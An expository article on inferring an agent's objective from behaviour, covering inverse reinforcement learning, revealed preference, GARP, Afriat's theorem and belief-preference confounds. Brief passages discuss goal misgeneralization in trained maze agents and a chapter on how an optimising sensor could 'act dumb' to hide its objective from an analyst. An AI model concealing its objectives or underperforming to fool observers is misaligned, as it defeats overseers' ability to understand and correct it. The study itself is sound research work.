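# Inferring an Agent's Objective from Its Behaviour: What Revealed Preference and Inverse Reinforcement Learning Can and Cannot Recover

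## The problem of inferring an objective from behaviour

Inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour means working out what the agent is trying to bring about from a record of what it does. A film recommender, for example, has to estimate what a viewer likes from a log of what they picked. The viewer may not yet know what they like either. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) describes someone who tries a range of genres before finding that they like thrillers best. The early picks are partly experiments, so a recommender that treats each one as a preference will keep offering westerns to a person who watched one to find out whether they liked them.

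Sometimes a machine has to infer what humans want, as the recommender does, and sometimes people want to infer what a machine is pursuing. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published example of the first kind. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on the estimate improved overall route quality by 16 to 24%. As an example of the second kind, *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) assigns a value to each state of an environment, fits those values to the actions a language model took there, and interprets the result as what the model values. The mathematics is much the same in both cases, but the other available evidence differs, because a developer can inspect a network's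 weights and training history and nobody can do that with a film viewer.

Economists studied how to infer objectives from behaviour well before computer scientists did. Their theory of revealed preference starts from the inference that a person prefers the option they chose to the other options they had. Stuart Russell posed the machine learning version in 1998, and in 2000 he and Andrew Ng set it out formally, with three algorithms, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, a number that scores each step, and an algorithm finds behaviour that earns a lot of it. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the algorithm starts with the behaviour and looks for the reward. Ng and Russell saw IRL as a way to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what natural systems optimise. Teaching from demonstrations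 matters because for many tasks, such as scrambling an egg, nobody knows what reward to write down.

### States, actions and rewards

IRL describes the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has these parts:

- the states $s$ that the agent can be in (for the viewer, what they have seen so far);
- the actions $a$ open to it (the titles on the menu);
- the dynamics $\tau(s' \mid s,a)$, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next;
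- the reward function $R(s,a,s')$, which attaches a number to each step from a state, by an action, to a next state;
- the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, and on nothing earlier. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the rule, possibly random, that says which action the agent takes in each state. The usual assumption is that the agent pursues the discounted return,

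$$G=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}).$$

Suppose a viewer with $\gamma = 0.9$ is choosing between three comedies worth 1 each and a series whose first two episodes are worth nothing and whose third is worth 4:

- comedies: $1 + 0.9 \times 1 + 0.81 \times 1 = 2.71$
- series: $0 + 0.9 \times 0 + 0.81 \times 4 = 3.24$

The series has the higher discounted value here, but at $\gamma = 0.5$ the comedies do, by 1.75 to 1. An observer who sees the viewer start the series can therefore learn about their taste only by assuming how patient they are.

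The value of a state, $V^{\pi}(s)$, is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows $\pi$. The value of an action, $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the return it can expect if it takes $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards; this is the Q-function. A star marks the values under the best possible policy, which satisfy

$$Q^{*}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s',a')\big].$$

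If the viewer commits to one option and nothing follows, $Q^{*}$ is 2.71 for the comedies and 3.24 for the series. In the textbook IRL problem, the observer knows the whole MDP except $R$ and sees the policy or a sample of it.

### Three assumed links between reward and action

Someone who sees only actions needs a rule that connects them to rewards. This assumed rule is the behavioural model, and Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, find that most of the literature uses one of three. The simplest takes the agent to be optimal, so that it only ever picks actions with the highest value:

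$$\pi(a\mid s)>0\;\Rightarrow\; a\in\arg\max_{a'}Q^{*}(s,a').$$

People slip, though. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(\beta Q^{*}(s,a))}{\sum_{a'}\exp(\beta Q^{*}(s,a'))}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliable the agent is. When $\beta$ is positive, the agent makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The viewer above picks the series 63% of the time with $\beta=1$, 93% with $\beta=5$, and 50% with $\beta=0$.

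The maximum causal entropy model has the agent pursue randomness as well as reward. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\big(R(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\alpha H(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where the entropy $H$ measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices and $\alpha$ is the weight on it. The resulting policy has the Boltzmann shape again, but with a "soft" Q-function in place of $Q^{*}$:

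$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp(Q^{S}(s,a)/\alpha)}{\sum_{a'}\exp(Q^{S}(s,a')/\alpha)},$$

$$Q^{S}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma\alpha\log\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q^{S}(s',a')/\alpha\big)\Big].$$

The logarithm replaces the maximum, so a state is worth more when it offers more options. With $\alpha=1$, a state that offers two continuations worth 1 each has a soft value of $1+\log 2\approx 1.69$, against an ordinary value of 1. Skalse and Abate motivate this with the example of a traveller of limited ability, who may choose a direct train over a slightly faster route with several changes because mistakes on the faster route have worse consequences.

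The observer's choice of noisy model can change the inferred objective. Suppose an agent keeps heading for a room with many exits. Under the Boltzmann model, the observer has to infer that the room, or something beyond it, is rewarding, whereas under the entropy model the exits alone may be enough to explain the behaviour. Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that, with the scales matched, the entropy model gives the same choice probabilities as a standard econometric model in which the agent is fully optimal but has small random shocks of taste that the observer cannot see. No record of states and actions can therefore distinguish an agent that values randomness for its own sake from one whose tastes vary randomly. All of these models also assume that the agent knows its own rewards, or acts as if it did, but the film viewer is still learning what they like.

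The main families of IRL methods build on these assumptions. Max-margin methods, which go back to Ng and Russell, assume the agent is optimal. Many rewards would make it so, including one that is zero everywhere, so these methods pick a reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. Maximum-entropy methods describe each step by a few features, such as distance or slope, and adjust the weights on them until the modelled agent's average feature totals match the real agent's. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains how entropy then breaks ties between candidate rewards. Bayesian methods start with a prior over reward functions and update it on each observed action using a noisy choice rule, usually Boltzmann, to produce a probability distribution over reward functions.

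### What "true objective" can mean

The "true objective" of a trained machine could mean any of three things, which Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The base objective is the reward that trained the agent. The mesa-objective is a goal represented inside the agent, if it has one, which it uses to choose between possible outputs. The behavioural objective is the function that best summarises what the agent does, and they define it as whatever perfect IRL would recover.

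"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to navigate mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes happens to be red. A network that searches internally for routes to red things would earn the maximum reward. An observer with a log of the training runs might summarise the behaviour as "goes to red doors", which fits the log but matches neither the reward (doors) nor the internal goal (red things). The reward and the internal goal can be told apart only in a maze with a blue door and a red object that is not a door, where this agent goes to the object.

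In one task from *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), a simulated mouse earned a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. When the cheese was in the corner, the mouse could reach it by heading for either the cheese or the corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, some of the trained mice did badly at reaching it but scored well on a separate reward for reaching the corner, which the researchers had never used in training.

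Whether a network holds a goal inside it is harder to settle. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) identified 11 internal channels that track where the cheese is. By editing just one of them, the researchers could steer the agent towards a square they chose. In 13-by-13 mazes, the agent's normalised probability of taking the path to that square averaged 0.65, or 0.70 when they edited all 11 channels. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network had other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not found. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes instead that networks do not directly encode goals. It reports training up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks, and finding that a second classifier could not learn to tell from their raw weights which task each had been trained for. The conclusion looks too strong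 for this experiment, which examined only the weights of simple classifiers, whereas the maze researchers studied an agent's network activity as it ran.

A behavioural objective always exists, because any system is optimal under a reward of 1 for doing what it in fact does and 0 for anything else. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a bottle cap meets this standard. A reward that fits the behaviour is therefore not by itself evidence that the agent has a goal. To find such evidence, an observer has to examine the agent's internal workings or test whether the same reward still fits when circumstances change. Some of this examination is already possible. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports decoding a language model agent's representation of its surroundings, and its plans, from its internal activity.

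### Predicting an agent and knowing its objective

A program can learn to predict a viewer's next pick by copying the pattern of past picks, without assuming that the viewer is pursuing anything. Computer scientists call this imitation learning, and economists' reduced-form models are closely related. Estimating a reward function is more ambitious. The estimate will be rough when the log of picks is short and less rough as the log grows. Identification is the question of whether exactly one reward function would fit a log that never ended.

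Kang puts this question before any choice of method, because two rewards that produce the same behaviour also produce the same data, so no estimator can tell them apart. As a simple example, adding 5 to every reward when $\gamma=0.9$ raises every policy's return over an endless future by $5/(1-0.9)=50$. This doesn't change the ranking of policies or, under all three models, the behaviour. This ambiguity is harmless, but theorists have proved that much larger families of rewards are indistinguishable in the same way.

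An observer could therefore predict every action and still not know the objective. Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment, imagines having a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and unlimited computing power to study it. Someone would still have to decide which entries express what the person wants and which are mistakes. Better prediction cannot help, because the table already predicts every action correctly. Steinhardt and Evans give a smaller example, in which someone sets out for a café that has already closed. The person presumably wanted the walk if they knew it was closed, and wanted a drink if they didn't. An observer could find out which by telling them it is closed and seeing whether they still go, but it is much less clear what data would show whether a lifelong habit is a preference or an error.

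These problems often don't matter, because copying a skill in the setting where the expert demonstrated it doesn't require knowing the expert's reward function. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that their algorithm may never recover that function but still produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert, as measured by the unknown function.

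Accurate prediction is not enough when the setting changes. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a person who spends 99 days on a boring task for the sake of a goal on day 100. A program that models the person as enjoying boring tasks is right 99% of the time, and a program with the right goal but small errors elsewhere could easily be less accurate. An assistant that relied on the more accurate program would line up more boring tasks for day 101. Rawat and Rust describe a real case, Denmark's car tax. The tax on new cars had been very high for so long that past purchases offered little guide to what a cut would do. Economists instead estimated what car owners want and simulated other tax rates. They found that a lower tax on new cars with a higher one on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. A summary of past purchases could not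 have supported the claim that most Danes would be better off.

For artificial agents, the worry is how they will behave in a new deployment. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that a world model guides the agent's behaviour and derive bounds on what an observer can predict about the agent in an unseen environment from behavioural data alone. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead examines how far knowledge of an agent's training pipeline predicts its behaviour in unfamiliar environments. It covers agents from more than 100 pipelines, each in over 250 such environments.

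The objective also matters to anyone who wants to help the agent do better. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, inferred the preferences of agents that acted imperfectly, then computed policies that served those preferences better than the agents' own behaviour had. They could do this because they assumed that the agents' errors followed the Boltzmann rule. Christiano objects that with people the result depends almost entirely on the assumed model of errors, because that model determines which parts of a person's behaviour the helper should discard, and human decisions are not simply rational choices plus noise. A simple error model may be adequate for driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts that it would be for designing a city or running a company.

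## What consistent choices reveal about preferences

Economists who use revealed preference first check whether any stable ranking of the options could have produced an agent's purchases, and only then try to estimate that ranking. The check needs no model of the agent's mistakes, and two purchases can be enough to expose an inconsistency. IRL methods, by contrast, assume from the start that the agent is pursuing some reward.

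### Direct and indirect comparisons

Paul Samuelson launched the approach in 1938, hoping to explain what consumers buy without the concept of utility. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give the modern definitions. Let $x^t$ be the bundle of goods that a shopper buys at time $t$, written as a list of quantities, and let $p^t$ be the list of prices, so that the shopper spends $p^t\cdot x^t$. The purchase directly reveals a preference for $x^t$ over another bundle $y$ if $y$ would have cost no more:

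$$p^t\cdot x^t\ge p^t\cdot y.$$

If $y$ would have cost strictly less, the preference is strict, because the shopper could have bought $y$ and spent the money left over on something extra. This assumes local non-satiation, which means that the shopper would always welcome some small change to a bundle.

Purchases can also reveal preferences indirectly. If a shopper buys A when B was affordable, and on another day buys B when C was affordable, the two purchases together reveal a preference for A over C, even if the shopper never had to choose between them. Samuelson's original axiom compared bundles only two at a time. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to chains of purchases and proved the result equivalent to ordinal utility theory, in which consumers rank bundles and buy the highest-ranked one they can afford. Samuelson's programme had set out to do without utility, but according to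 Stanley Wong's *Foundations of Paul Samuelson's Revealed Preference Theory* (2006), economists generally agree that Houthakker's proof brought it to a successful conclusion.

Economists now test purchase records against the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which Hal Varian named in 1982. GARP rules out cycles in which purchases reveal a preference for $x$ over $z$, either directly or through a chain of purchases, while the purchase of $z$ reveals a strict preference for $z$ over $x$.

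### Afriat's theorem

Anyone who maximises a utility function in which more is better will satisfy GARP, since a cycle would make some bundle better than itself. The converse is much less obvious. Afriat (1964), in *The Construction of Utility Functions from Expenditure Data*, a working paper that reached a journal in 1967, proved that every finite record without such a cycle fits some utility function. In the form that Dziewulski and colleagues give, the theorem makes four statements about a finite record equivalent:

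1. Some locally non-satiated preference ranking fits the record.
2. The record satisfies GARP.
3. There are numbers $u^t$, and strictly positive numbers $\lambda^t$, such that for every pair of purchases $s$ and $t$,
$$u^s\le u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x^s-x^t).$$
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits the record.

The inequalities in the third statement are Afriat's inequalities. $u^t$ is the utility of $x^t$, the bundle the agent bought at time $t$, and $\lambda^t$ is roughly what one more unit of money was worth to the agent then. If another bundle would have cost 3 more at time $t$, it can be better than $x^t$ by at most $3\lambda^t$. If it would have cost 3 less, it must be worse by at least $3\lambda^t$.

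Given numbers that satisfy the inequalities, it is easy to write down a utility function:

$$U(x)=\min_t\big\{u^t+\lambda^t\,p^t\cdot(x-x^t)\big\}.$$

For any bundle that the agent could afford at time $t$, the term for $t$ is at most $u^t$, so the bundle's utility is also at most $u^t$. The inequalities guarantee that $x^t$ has utility $u^t$, so the agent did as well as it could at every set of prices. The harder part of the proof is showing that such numbers exist whenever GARP holds.

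The theorem also shows that some common assumptions about utility can't be tested with a finite record of this kind. One is concavity, which means roughly that each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the last. If any locally non-satiated ranking fits the record, a concave function fits it too, so the record can't show that the agent's real utility isn't concave. Local non-satiation still has to be assumed, because without it a utility function that gives every bundle the same value would fit any record, just as a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal in IRL.

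Consider an agent that buys (4,1), four units of the first good and one of the second, at prices (1,2). Later, at prices (2,1), it buys (1,4). The two bundles cost:

| | (4,1) | (1,4) |
|---|---|---|
| at prices (1,2) | 6 | 9 |
| at prices (2,1) | 9 | 6 |

Each time the agent spent 6, and the other bundle would have cost 9. Neither purchase reveals anything about how the agent ranks the two bundles, so there can be no cycle and GARP holds. Afriat's inequalities reduce to

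$$u^2-u^1\le 3\lambda^1,\qquad u^1-u^2\le 3\lambda^2.$$

With both $\lambda$s set to 1, the two utilities can differ by up to 3 in either direction. The utility function with $u^1=0$ and $u^2=2$ ranks (1,4) higher, and the one with $u^1=2$ and $u^2=0$ ranks (4,1) higher. Both fit the purchases perfectly, but they predict different future purchases. If both goods cost 1 and the agent has 5 to spend, it will buy (1.5, 3.5) under the first function and (3.5, 1.5) under the second.

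A milder ambiguity also remains, because doubling every utility, or applying any other increasing transformation, leaves the ranking, and therefore every choice, unchanged. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, concludes that a single best-fitting utility function is not a useful estimate, and works with the whole set of functions that fit. An observer can still make predictions from this set, but they will be ranges. Observing more purchases narrows down the possible rankings, especially if the agent could have afforded several of the bundles it bought on other occasions, but it can't distinguish between utility functions that produce the same ranking.

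Classical IRL also reduces to a finite set of linear inequalities, as Krishnamurthy points out. Unlike those, Afriat's inequalities may have no solution, which means that no increasing utility function fits the purchases. The observer can check this with little computation, either by using a standard algorithm that tests GARP in a number of steps proportional to $N^3$ for $N$ purchases, or by giving the inequalities to a linear programming solver.

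### How far choices fall short, and how easily they pass

Suppose the agent had made the same two purchases the other way round, buying (1,4) at prices (1,2) and (4,1) at prices (2,1). It would have spent 9 each time, when the other bundle cost only 6. Each purchase would reveal a strict preference for the bundle bought over the other, so the two preferences would form a cycle. Afriat's inequalities become $u^2\le u^1-3\lambda^1$ and $u^1\le u^2-3\lambda^2$. Adding them gives $0\le-3(\lambda^1+\lambda^2)$, which is impossible because both $\lambda$s are positive.

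Real records often contain a few small violations, so economists also want to know how serious a failure is. Afriat's answer was the critical cost efficiency index. Choose a number $e$ between 0 and 1, and count a purchase as revealing a preference for $x^t$ over $y$ only if $y$ would have cost no more than a fraction $e$ of what the agent spent:

$$e\,p^t\cdot x^t\ge p^t\cdot y.$$

The preference is strict if the inequality is strict. The index is the largest $e$ at which the record satisfies GARP under this looser definition. In the swapped example, $e=2/3$ shrinks each budget from 9 to 6, exactly the cost of the other bundle. The agent could then be indifferent between the two, so GARP is not violated. At any higher $e$, both preferences are strict and GARP is violated again, so the index is 2/3. Roughly, the choices fit an agent that has a stable ranking but wastes up to a third of its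 money. In the original example, the index is 1.

The index is a single number determined by the worst cycle in the record. One careless purchase among a thousand can produce a low score, and the score doesn't show which purchase caused it. An alternative is to find the largest subset of purchases that satisfies GARP, but this method treats a violation of a penny the same as a violation of half the budget.

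A high score on a GARP test is weak evidence of a stable ranking if almost any agent would score as well. The test's power is the probability that it detects an agent without a stable ranking, usually modelled as a shopper who picks at random. If this shopper has 6 to spend at each of the two sets of prices above, the budget lines cross at (2,2). A cycle arises only if each pick lies on the part of its line that the shopper could also have afforded at the other prices, which is a third of the line. If the shopper picks uniformly along the lines, the chance of a violation is $1/3\times1/3=1/9$, so the shopper would pass eight times out of nine. If only income changed and prices stayed in proportion, the lines would never cross, and nobody who spent the full budget could fail. Researchers who now give GARP tests to language models also need to choose budgets that cross often.

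An observer who controls the prices can make the test more demanding. Krishnamurthy considers a drone used to test whether an enemy radar is optimising something. The drone's manoeuvres act as the prices and the radar's settings as the bundle, and one chapter covers how to choose manoeuvres that make the statistical test less likely to err. The same chapter also covers how a sensor that does maximise a utility function could hide this, or "act dumb", in the words of the chapter's heading. A record of choices is weaker evidence if the agent knows that someone is analysing its choices.

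Failing the test doesn't prove that an agent lacks a coherent ranking either. Dziewulski and colleagues report Polisson and Quah's result that a utility maximiser can violate GARP if every good comes only in whole units. The money left over after buying a cheaper bundle may be too little to buy anything else, so choosing the more expensive one doesn't necessarily show a strict preference. The test also assumes that the ranking stays the same. A shopper whose tastes changed between two purchases may fail even though each purchase was what they wanted at the time, and so may a film viewer who is still finding out what they like.

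### From a function that fits to an objective

The reasoning that leads from choices to an objective has three steps:

1. The agent's choices are consistent.
2. So some utility function fits them.
3. So that function is the agent's objective.

Afriat's theorem justifies the move from the first step to the second. The move to the third is harder to justify because many functions fit the same purchases. Even if the observer has seen enough purchases to leave only one ranking, there are two well-known reasons to doubt that it captures what the agent is trying to bring about.

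The economist Amartya Sen describes a dinner guest who sees one apple left in the bowl and takes nothing, because taking the last one would be rude. If there were two apples, the guest would take one. The guest's choice between an apple and nothing therefore depends on what else is on offer, which violates the standard consistency conditions, even though the guest has a clear aim, to have an apple if manners allow. An observer who sees the guest only on evenings when one apple is left will see consistent choices. A utility function that ranks taking nothing above taking an apple fits them all, and an observer who treats that function as the guest's objective will wrongly conclude that the guest dislikes apples.

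The observer seems to have described the options badly. Taking the last apple is different from taking one of two apples, and the guest's choices are consistent once these count as separate options. But if every difference in the menu makes a new option, then no two choices ever involve the same options and no record can be inconsistent. The observer has to decide which differences matter to the agent, and the choices alone don't settle that.

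The philosopher Daniel Hausman raises the second doubt, which is about belief. An agent can prefer $x$ to $y$ and still choose $y$ if it wrongly thinks $x$ is unavailable. In an example from Francesco Guala, Vincent and Tony both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio, but Tony prefers Vesuvio and mistakenly believes it is closed. A record of where they ate would not show this difference in their preferences.

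Hausman adds that people have preferences about things they never get to choose. A voter chooses how to mark a ballot but not who wins. To predict how someone will vote between two new candidates, it helps to know what they thought of the previous candidates' policies, not just which one they voted for. Similarly, a player in a game picks a move partly for the sake of outcomes that only the opponent can select. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, recommends abandoning revealed preference altogether. He thinks its defenders turned a legitimate concern about whether economics is testable into a mistaken ban on mentioning mental states.

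Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, concedes that economists need to know something about an agent's mind, but only to identify the options it was choosing between. On this approach, Tony chose from a list that didn't include Vesuvio. Once the economist has the list right, "prefers" can still mean only "does or would choose". Hausman replies that this makes the objects of choice unobservable, since Vincent and Tony now count as having made different choices and nothing in their behaviour shows the difference. He also argues that what someone *would* choose depends on what they would believe about their options, so a disposition to choose is already a mental preference.

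The behavioural reading of preference has other advantages besides letting economists ignore psychology. Most philosophers of decision theory think the theory explains choices as everyday explanations do, by citing mental states. Thoma disagrees in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*. Everyday explanations cite preferences between coarse options, such as coffee and tea. Someone who prefers coffee may still have tea on the morning of an important meeting to calm their nerves. Decision theory needs preferences that hold in every context, so the options must be as detailed as coffee-on-the-morning-of-a-meeting. Thoma doubts that people have attitudes to options this detailed. Hausman replies that actual choices are no more detailed than the attitudes, and that context-independence is an idealisation on either view. But he accepts that a behavioural notion of preference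 is more general, since it applies to committees, animals and robots without our having to settle what goes on in their minds.

Other philosophers side with Hausman on the main question. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that preferences and beliefs are real in the way electrons are, and that a science may refer to things it can't observe directly. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, reviews recent attempts to rehabilitate the theory and rejects them.

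Who wins this argument matters less for inferring objectives than it might seem, because the observer has to find out what the agent believes either way. If "prefers" only means "does or would choose", the third step is true more or less by definition, but the utility function is then a summary of behaviour, and Hubinger and colleagues' bottle cap has such a function too. If preferences are mental states, the third step is a substantial claim, and it is false for Tony unless the observer knows what he believed. Thoma's own version also requires that knowledge, because the observer can't write down Tony's options without it.

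### Trading belief against desire

It would help if choices could reveal beliefs along with preferences. The difficulty is that the two can compensate for each other exactly. Suppose a farmer can have one of two contracts. One pays 100 in a dry year and nothing in a wet year, and the other pays 120 in a wet year and nothing in a dry one. The farmer takes the first. Two quite different farmers would do this:

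- One believes that a dry year has probability 0.6 and values money equally in both kinds of year. The contracts are worth $0.6\times100=60$ and $0.4\times120=48$.
- The other believes that a dry year has probability 0.3, but values money 3.5 times as much in a dry year, when the crop fails. The contracts are worth $0.3\times3.5\times100=105$ and $0.7\times120=84$.

The second farmer's values are 1.75 times the first farmer's, for these contracts and for any others. The two will therefore make the same choice every time. Nothing is special about these numbers. If $p$ is the agent's probability for each state of the world and $q$ is any other set of probabilities that gives no state zero, then

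$$\sum_s p(s)\,u(x,s)=\sum_s q(s)\left[\frac{p(s)}{q(s)}\,u(x,s)\right].$$

An agent with beliefs $q$ and the utilities in brackets behaves exactly like an agent with beliefs $p$ and utilities $u$.

Offering the farmers bets on the weather would not separate them. The second farmer values money 3.5 times as much in a dry year as in a wet one, so they will accept the same bets as the first. Showing them a forecast doesn't work either. If the forecast is twice as likely to appear before a dry year as before a wet one, the first farmer's weights on the two states go from $0.6:0.4$ to $1.2:0.4$, and the second's go from $1.05:0.7$ to $2.1:0.7$. Both ratios are then 3 to 1. The observer could separate the farmers by getting both to accept a particular probability in place of their own. If both came to think that dry and wet years were equally likely, the first farmer would be indifferent between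 equal payments in the two kinds of year, and the second would prefer the payment in the dry year. But the observer would have to know that the farmers had really accepted that probability, which is again a fact about their beliefs.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem is often described as showing that choices reveal both beliefs and utilities. Savage considers an agent that ranks every possible "act", where an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. If the rankings satisfy his postulates, the agent maximises expected utility with a single set of probabilities, and its utilities are fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit. Two of the postulates concern the problem of the farmers. One requires the agent to rank consequences the same way in every state, which excludes somebody who prefers an umbrella to a sun hat only in the rain. Another requires that the size of the prize not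 affect which event the agent prefers to bet on.

These postulates don't exclude the second farmer, who makes the same choices as the first and so satisfies the same postulates. Savage excludes the second farmer by assuming that utility depends on the consequence alone, so that 100 is worth the same in a dry year as in a wet one. The probabilities are unique only among descriptions of the agent that make this assumption, and choices cannot show whether it is true of the agent. Replacing it by treating "100 in a dry year" as a consequence in its own right would require the agent to rank an act that delivers "100 in a dry year" when the year is wet, because Savage's theorem needs a ranking of acts that deliver any consequence in any state.

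### When the observer cannot see what the agent knows

Often an observer knows the true state of the world but not what the agent noticed about it. An online film service can see which thumbnails a viewer clicked on, but not what the viewer noticed. The economists Andrew Caplin and Mark Dean, among others, developed a version of revealed preference for this situation. The observer records how often the agent takes each action in each state, then checks whether those frequencies would be optimal for some utility function and some information the agent might have had.

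The first condition is called "no improving action switches". Let $\mu(s)$ be the prior probability of state $s$ and $P(a\mid s)$ the frequency with which the agent takes action $a$ in that state. For every action $a$ that the agent takes and every alternative $b$, the utilities must satisfy

$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,P(a\mid s)\,\big[u(a,s)-u(b,s)\big]\ge 0.$$

In words, the agent could not have done better by switching to $b$ every time it chose $a$. We can apply this condition without knowing the agent's information. The agent may have chosen $a$ on different evidence at different times, but if $a$ was the best action given the evidence each time, it was also the best on average across those times.

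A factory inspector accepts or rejects parts, half of which are faulty. An observer later opens every part and finds that the inspector rejected 80% of the faulty ones and 20% of the sound ones. So 80% of the rejected parts were faulty, as were 20% of the accepted parts. Rejecting the first group makes sense only if missing a fault costs at least a quarter as much as scrapping a sound part. Accepting the second group makes sense only if missing a fault costs at most four times as much. The observer can therefore infer that the ratio of the cost of missing a fault to the cost of scrapping a sound part lies between 1/4 and 4, without knowing how the inspector checked the parts. If the inspector had instead rejected 20% of the faulty parts and 80% of the sound ones, no positive costs would make both decisions sensible.

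The second condition, "no improving attention cycles", compares behaviour across several situations to test whether the agent directs its attention sensibly. Suppose each mistake costs 1 on the first production line and 10 on the second, and the inspector errs on 20% of parts on the first line and 40% on the second. The combined expected cost of mistakes on one part from each line is $0.2\times1+0.4\times10=4.2$. If the inspector swapped the two levels of care, it would be $0.4\times1+0.2\times10=2.4$. However tiring attention is, the inspector could have saved money with the same total effort. An observer who didn't know the stakes would naturally infer that mistakes on the second line matter less to the inspector than those on the first.

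Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extend this to agents that decide when to stop gathering evidence. Their agent pays for each further observation and, once it stops, pays a cost that depends on its decision. The observer sees the true state and the decision, but not the observations or how accurate they were. There are infinitely many ways in which the agent could have gathered evidence, and the observer cannot check that it chose the best. So Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy watch it in $M$ environments that differ only in the costs of stopping, and use its behaviour in each one as the standard of comparison for the others. In simplified form, the observer looks for stopping costs $c_1,\dots,c_M$ such that

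$$J(\mu_m,c_m)\le J(\mu_n,c_m)\quad\text{for all } m,n,$$

where $\mu_m$ is now the agent's strategy in environment $m$ and $J$ is its total expected cost. Each strategy has to do at least as well in its own environment as the strategies from the other environments would have done there.

If no such costs exist, the agent isn't optimal. If some do, there is usually a whole set of them, which shrinks as the observer adds environments. To get a single estimate, Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy choose the member of the set that satisfies the inequalities by the widest margin, much as Ng and Russell did for rewards. For an agent that gathers evidence until it can decide between hypotheses, this method estimated the costs of wrong decisions with up to 95% accuracy.

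The test can establish optimality only relative to what the agent did in other environments. An agent that uses one mediocre strategy everywhere passes the comparison between environments automatically, for much the same reason that a random shopper passes GARP when budgets don't cross. The method also avoids the problem of the two farmers only by assuming that the observer knows the agent's prior $\mu$, which in practice usually means assuming that the prior matches the real frequency of each state. If the inspector wrongly believed that faults were rare, the observer would mistake that belief for indifference to faults.

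### Inferring beliefs and preferences together

In sequential problems, the relevant beliefs are about the dynamics, meaning where each action leads. Rawat and Rust describe both econometricians and IRL researchers as assuming that people maximise expected reward given their beliefs about the effects of their actions. The observer usually assumes these beliefs are correct, and so estimates the true dynamics from data and attributes them to the agent.

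This assumption does a great deal of work. Suppose it is dropped, and let $Q$ be any table of action values that explains the agent's behaviour, with $V(s')$ the highest value available in state $s'$. Then for any beliefs $b(s'\mid s,a)$ about the dynamics, however strange, the reward

$$R_b(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\sum_{s'}b(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')$$

gives the agent exactly those action values. Every set of beliefs comes with a reward that explains the behaviour equally well. If a viewer starts a film with a dark, moody poster and it turns out to be a romance, they may have wanted a thriller and misread the poster, or known what it was and wanted a romance.

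Estimating both an agent's reward and its beliefs requires information beyond its choices, and the estimate depends largely on what information the observer adds. One option is to fix the reward in some tasks. If the observer tells a person where to steer a vehicle and pays them for getting there, systematic steering errors are evidence of what the person believes about the controls. The observer can then use those beliefs to infer the person's goal in other tasks, assuming that the beliefs stay the same and that the person plans well given them. How well an agent plans is also unknown, and a wrong assumption about it can be offset by errors in the estimated reward or beliefs, so that the estimate still fits the behaviour.

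The observer can also restrict the reward. The formula above relies on being able to give each action its own reward in each state. Assuming instead that rewards depend only on the state, as the early IRL work did, rules out many combinations of belief and reward, because actions in the same state can then differ in value only through where the agent thinks they lead. This strong assumption would be wrong for a viewer who dislikes searching through menus. Even where it is right, there are generally far more unknown beliefs than constraints on them.

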